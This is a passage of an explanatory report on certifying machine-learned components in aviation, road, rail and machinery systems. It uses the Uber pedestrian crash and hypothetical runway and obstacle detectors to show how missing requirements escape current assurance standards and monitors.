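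A hazard analysis could have started with the hazard of hitting a pedestrian and identified crossing away from a crosswalk as a condition that leads to it. The sensors already delivered the woman's position, so the analysis would have led to a requirement that the software handle such crossings and to tests that included them. After the crash, Uber added crossing anywhere as a possible goal for pedestrians and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognized the woman from 88 meters away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

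### When a system can learn from service

One reply is that the list need not be complete at the start, because field monitoring and incident reports will reveal what is missing. This works well for parameters already in the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of heavy cargo aircraft that exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. A monitor can record each case, and engineers can then extend the speed range and collect new data.

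A missing parameter triggers no such alarm, so someone has to notice its consequences and trace them back to it. Uber's test vehicles had traveled the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators told investigators that they had encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them to handle this. The company knew that pedestrians did this but had not turned that knowledge into a software requirement.

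Learning from service also requires warnings before the harm. If an omitted condition leads to an accident in one out of 100 occurrences, then on average 99 harmless occurrences come before the first accident. Engineers who record and investigate these occurrences have a good chance of finding the problem in time.

Suppose that an omitted condition causes a catastrophe once in ten million flight hours, with no milder incidents first. This is a hundred times the rate that the FAA permits. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would still have a 74 percent chance of completing its first year without a catastrophe. The first one would come after 3.3 years on average, and it would be the first evidence in the service record that a parameter was missing.

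This kind of learning is acceptable for functions where people or other equipment catch the mistakes before they do harm. The MLEAP consortium gives the example of a program that helps inspectors find damage on aircraft. If inspectors still examine the whole surface themselves, they can report any dent that the program misses. Similarly, a train with a verified laser detector can brake for people without vests whom its camera system misses, and engineers then receive a picture of each missed case without anyone getting hurt. An air taxi that relies on one camera to find people on its landing site has no such protection, so the first person it misses may die.

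Developers can also limit the harm from unanticipated hazards during testing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each vehicle, stayed on a one-mile loop and drove at no more than 25 mph. It also kept the manufacturer's emergency braking on, which it had previously disabled during automated driving. At 25 mph, a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the operators and the emergency brakes have a better chance of preventing an accident.

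## What regulators and standards accept

Aviation authorities so far accept learned components only in functions whose failure would have limited consequences. Road standards give manufacturers more discretion over where to use them, while rail and machinery rules still rely on conventional protection. The regimes also differ in how strongly they press developers to look for distinctions the developers have not listed.

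### Learning assurance in European aviation

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, but these apply to aircraft only through aviation law. EASA therefore published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. It intends to apply the rules to certain aviation domains first and others later. The rules cover Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with people and act under their supervision.

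The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, will apply the general framework to individual domains.

In the meantime, developers can use EASA's concept paper. EASA can refer to the second issue, from 2024, when it sets requirements for an individual project, although that issue is not definitive guidance. EASA released a proposed third issue in June 2026 and took comments until August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also explores Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent.

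The evidence follows a process that Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, call W-shaped. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The W adds a second V for data and training:

1. Engineers assign requirements to the learned component.
2. They collect and label data according to those requirements.
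3. They choose performance measures and candidate models, then train the models and select one.
4. They evaluate the selected model on test data and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
5. They move the model to the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as required.
6. Independent reviewers check that the data match the requirements and that the engineers used them correctly.

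The process can reveal that the sensor, the encoder or the data lost a distinction if somebody named that distinction in the requirements. For example, if the requirements for a runway detector mention closed runways, step 2 requires pictures of them, and step 4 shows whether the model can tell them from open ones. If the requirements don't mention closed runways, the engineers collect pictures of open ones, the model passes its tests, and the reviewers correctly find that the data match the requirements.

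EASA's definition of learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, calls for confidence "that errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". An omitted requirement is not an error in the learning process, so the hazard analysis done before learning begins has to find it.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants what the system should not be used for and whether their evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. The first question may well lead an applicant with a runway detector to think of closed runways.

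Cima and colleagues also consider it essential to check during operation that inputs fit the expected distribution, because performance guarantees depend on that fit. The check is necessary, but it would not help with the opaque bottle, because a picture of the bottle fits the distribution equally well whether or not there is rice inside.

### Why approval stops at level C

EASA will at first accept learned components only at development assurance levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this limit to a lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance techniques. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as also ruling out safety-related systems that keep learning in service. Developers may still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

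The amount of testing required is another reason to stop at level C. That level usually goes with major failure conditions, and by the rule of three, it takes 300,000 failure-free hours to support their permitted failure rate. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could collect those hours in one year, with the component running but not in control. The same fleet would need 100 years for a hazardous failure condition, which usually calls for level B, and 10,000 years for a catastrophic one.

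In conventional aviation practice, if a catastrophe can happen only when two independent parts both fail, the system-development guideline ARP4754B lets designers develop one part to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. A learned detector at level C could then work beside an independent, verified monitor at level A.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower a learned component's level simply because it is one part of a larger system. This does not clearly rule out a lower level justified by an independent monitor, which is the credit that runtime assurance needs. EASA does expect additional safety measures when engineers cannot fully understand how a model works, so a monitor may be required even if it does not lower the component's level.

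EASA is more explicit about credit for tools used on the ground. It says in its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organization relies on the output without this check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

### The joint standard is still a draft

The FAA and EASA accept the same standard for conventional software, DO-178C, though it has a different name in Europe. A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE is writing a counterpart for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE (2026) describes it as the first international aviation standard of its kind.

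The committee has not published the standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target and reported that the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of December 31, 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records the same status on October 2. Documents with worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

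The delay matters because EASA wants to use the standard in its rulemaking. Even once finished, the first issue will cover only models that learn from labeled examples and do not change in service, and only up to level C. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment assigns level A or B.

Two ideas in the 2025 presentation are a concern when the input lacks a safety-critical distinction. First, the committee treats the sensors and processors that support a learned component as random hardware, which engineers judge by how often it breaks. A color camera that never breaks would have an excellent failure rate even if its images cannot show what is inside a bottle. Second, the presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting a certain amount of error. The component from the earlier worked example would pass an accuracy threshold of 98 percent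 because it was right in 98.5 percent of situations, even though it missed three quarters of the hazards. A separate threshold for missed hazards would reject it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a different objection, which is that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model.

### The US position

The FAA has issued no general rules for learned components. It prefers to learn from individual projects, agreeing with each applicant on the necessary evidence in an issue paper. FAA's *Technical Discipline* states that such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance, although the agency's 2024 roadmap keeps existing methods wherever they are adequate. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap as placing responsibility on the designer and developer, "not the AI itself".

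The best-documented precedent is a cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace. Its small neural network replaces a slower algorithm and suggests an efficient altitude, which the pilot can accept or reject. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance.

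The function is level D, the lowest level with any safety effect. Collins chose it for that reason, and the requirements were not relaxed because the network was a small part of a larger program. It is therefore a precedent for the paperwork but not for using a network in a safety-critical role. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's policy did not allow approvals above level C. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a participant in a separate FAA project, on AI in air traffic management, who said the project does not focus on "safety critical functions".

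In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should define requirements and provide evidence:

| Characteristic | What the applicant has to show | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the data | Expected outputs that ignore the distinction |
| Behavior | What the model does inside and outside its operating domain | Hazards inside the domain that nobody listed |
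| Expected error | How large the error is likely to be in use | A rare hazard hidden in an average |
| Confidence | How good the calculated output is, statistically | Conditions absent from the sample |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | An output that ought to change and does not |
| Data completeness | That the data cover all valid input values | Different situations with the same input |

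The FAA calls a model's behavior "intended" when the input lies inside the operating domain and "unintended" when it lies outside. If the domain's parameters don't include runway closure, a closed runway lies inside the domain, and guiding an aircraft to it would count as intended behavior.

### Overarching properties and hybrid certification

The FAA and NASA are also considering a way for applicants to get unconventional software approved without following a standard step by step. The applicant would argue that the product has three "overarching properties". Intent means that the specified behavior correctly and completely captures what people need. Correctness means that the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product that the specification does not require causes no unacceptable harm.

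A missing distinction can violate either intent or correctness. A runway detector violates intent if its specification omits closed runways, and correctness if the specification includes them but the encoder drops the painted X that marks them. Reviewers who check intent have to compare the specification with the real task, so they could catch an omission that a reviewer who only traces requirements to tests can miss, but only if they think of closed runways themselves.

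*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a hypothetical system that keeps the aircraft's nose pointed along the center of the runway after touchdown. The researchers assume the system is level A so that they can analyze the approach rigorously. Cameras on the nose and both wings take pictures, neural networks estimate the aircraft's distance and heading relative to the center line, and the flight management system and autopilot steer. The researchers look for failures in the whole system, in the perception subsystems and in the networks. They also place a requirement on the conventional flight management system, so the safety case does not rest on the networks alone.

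The same distinction could still be missing for all three cameras, for example if none of the networks has learned to tell old paint on a repaired runway from the new center line.

The researchers also discuss hybrid certification, which generally means using the new kind of argument for the learned part and established standards, such as DO-178C, for the rest. Developers don't have to redo the evidence for ordinary software, but they have to justify every assumption about the network's output that the conventional parts rely on. The FAA sponsored the study, but the study does not represent FAA policy. Paul and colleagues had earlier tried the approach only on a level D function, whose failure would have minor consequences, and they say it needs further work before it is practical across different levels of criticality.

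ASTM F3269, a voluntary industry standard for runtime assurance on aircraft, gives the clearest credit for a monitor. Developers apply the rigor that the hazard requires to the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and can apply less to the learned component. The 2017 version covered uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended the standard to aircraft systems in general.

F3269 requires a project to show that the monitor detects each hazard in time, but not that the learned component keeps every distinction. Engineers will find a missing distinction if they check which of the monitor's inputs would reveal each hazard on their list. They cannot rely on the standard to identify hazards they left off that list.

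### Road vehicles

Road standards deal most directly with hazards that arise without a fault. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make known hazardous scenarios safe enough and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also distinguishes a weakness in the system from the condition that triggers it. For a network that recognizes road workers by their orange vests, the weakness is its reliance on vests, and a worker without one is the triggering condition.

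Developers can partly estimate what they have not found. Suppose test drivers record 1,000 surprising situations and sort them into types, and 50 of the types occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, predicts that about 5 percent (50 ÷ 1,000) of future surprises will belong to a type that nobody has recorded. It assumes that future driving resembles the test drives, and it counts only situations that somebody noticed, so it leaves out hazards that caused no visible incident.

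ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component, turn them into requirements for the data, and use the results to argue that the component is safe enough in its vehicle. UL 4600 applies to the whole automated product. The manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and an independent assessor reviews it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the manufacturer must address or justify not addressing. These lists help manufacturers identify distinctions that have already caused problems for other companies.

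Under ISO 26262, when two sufficiently independent elements guard against the same hazard, designers may assign ASIL D, the strictest integrity level, to one and only ordinary quality management to the other. A learned planner could be the second element if a conventional, verified monitor meets ASIL D by itself. The monitor then needs enough information to prevent the hazard without relying on the planner.

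Learned perception already has a safety-critical role in Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry passengers in several US cities. State agencies permit these services, but no authority certifies the perception network, and US manufacturers themselves declare that their cars meet federal safety standards. The taxis therefore provide operating experience with learned perception but no precedent for certifying it as a component.

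### Rail and machinery

Rail developers in the EU can show that a risk is acceptable by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the new system with an existing one, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body assesses the result. No established code of practice covers a learned obstacle detector on an ordinary line, so its developers have to rely on the other two methods.

Comparing the system with a human driver can expose a missing distinction. Drivers brake for people in any clothes, so an assessor who checks whether the data cover everything drivers react to may find only people in vests. An explicit risk estimate is harder to defend. For a failure that could kill a small number of people, the EU's target is one failure per ten million operating hours, which is also the rate Peleska and colleagues set for their freight train. Their six camera channels meet this target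 only if they hardly ever fail together.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". That phrase is a better fit for a component that keeps learning than for one with frozen weights, so manufacturers of frozen models may dispute whether it covers their products. The regulation also requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to stay within its defined task and movement space.

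The AI Act would have added requirements for data, accuracy and human oversight to many of these components. In 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws, removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The EU now has to set AI-specific requirements for machines through machinery law, much as it does for aircraft through aviation law.

Factories can often avoid the problem with a conventional safety device. Suppose a robot arm uses a learned camera system to slow down when a worker approaches, and a certified laser scanner cuts the power if anything enters the area within the arm's reach. The safety claim rests on the scanner, which does not need to recognize people. If the camera system misses someone in unusual clothes, the scanner triggers an emergency stop, which interrupts work but prevents injury. This works because a stopped robot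 arm is usually safe and the manufacturer can decide where the protected area begins.

| Regime | Where a missing distinction is most likely to surface | Credit for a monitor or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | Requirements and operating domain, before data collection | Extra protection expected, but no automatic reduction in level |
| FAA issue papers | Discussion of the individual project | Depends on the project |
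| ASTM F3269 | Check of the monitor's inputs against each hazard | Yes, this is the purpose of the standard |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Search for triggering conditions | Yes, as part of the vehicle's design |
| UL 4600 | Independent review of the safety case | Yes, if the safety case justifies it |
| EU rail rules | Comparison with a human driver | Yes, but independence is hard to show for learned channels |
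| EU machinery rules | Risk assessment of the machine | Yes, a conventional device can carry the safety function |

### Where the safety claim should rest

These rules reflect a disagreement about what engineers can claim. Some regulators and researchers think enough evidence about data, training and testing can justify a safety claim for the learned component itself. Others would trust the component as little as possible and base the safety claim on the conventional parts around it. The researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby describe both positions in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) and start from the second.

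One argument for certifying the learned component itself is that some functions, such as recognizing a runway, have no conventional substitute. If a conventional monitor could do the job just as well, the network would be unnecessary. If the safety claim may rest only on conventional parts, these functions can never count toward it, even if they would prevent accidents. EASA's paper points out that some AI applications reduce risks in ways that conventional methods cannot.

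Full rigor for the component also prevents a team from accepting a poor model because it relies on a monitor. Such a model can trigger the fallback so often that operators are tempted to disable it. The NASA recommendations by Agogino and colleagues also include checking the component's requirements themselves, which partly addresses the problem of missing distinctions.

On the opposing side, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how critical software behaves to justify trusting it, and that this is not feasible for learned components. Testing cannot replace that understanding at the highest levels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* makes the same point about EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can establish correct behavior over a very large input space. The National Academies' finding that engineers lack practical methods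 to prevent or detect shortcuts also counts against a strong claim for the component, as does the possibility that two models with identical test results behave differently once an input changes.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they make decisions, and that people must keep sole authority to decide. But pilots can correct a system only if they notice the danger in time, so EASA's paper warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

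The weakness of relying on conventional parts lies in what those parts can sense. Suppose a learned component misses a hazard once in 1,000 hours, and a guard prevents the harm unless it fails or cannot sense the hazard. The rate of harm is then

rate of harm = *r* · [*u* + (1 − *u*) · *f*]

Here *r* is the component's miss rate, *u* is the share of its misses that involve hazards the guard cannot sense, and *f* is the probability that the guard fails on a hazard it can sense. If the guard never fails on hazards it can sense, but cannot sense the hazard in a tenth of the component's misses, harm occurs once in 10,000 hours. To meet a target of one harmful event in a billion hours, at most one in a million of the component's misses may involve a hazard the guard cannot sense. No proof about the guard's software can establish that share, because it depends on the world and on what the component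 misses.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other road users, which is hard to do without machine learning. They conclude that both approaches are needed, along a spectrum from full trust in the learned component to almost none.

For functions at levels A and B, the stronger case is still for basing the safety claim on conventional parts wherever they can detect the hazard. Statistical evidence cannot demonstrate the required failure rates, and neither EASA's initial policy nor the draft joint standard gives developers a way to claim those levels for a learned component. An airliner can check an up-to-date list of closed runways, so it doesn't have to rely on a network to recognize the painted X that marks one. Because an air taxi can't use a list to detect people on its landing site, its developers would have to add a sensor that detects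 them by other means, fence off the site, or limit the service to conditions where a person the network missed could still get out of the way.
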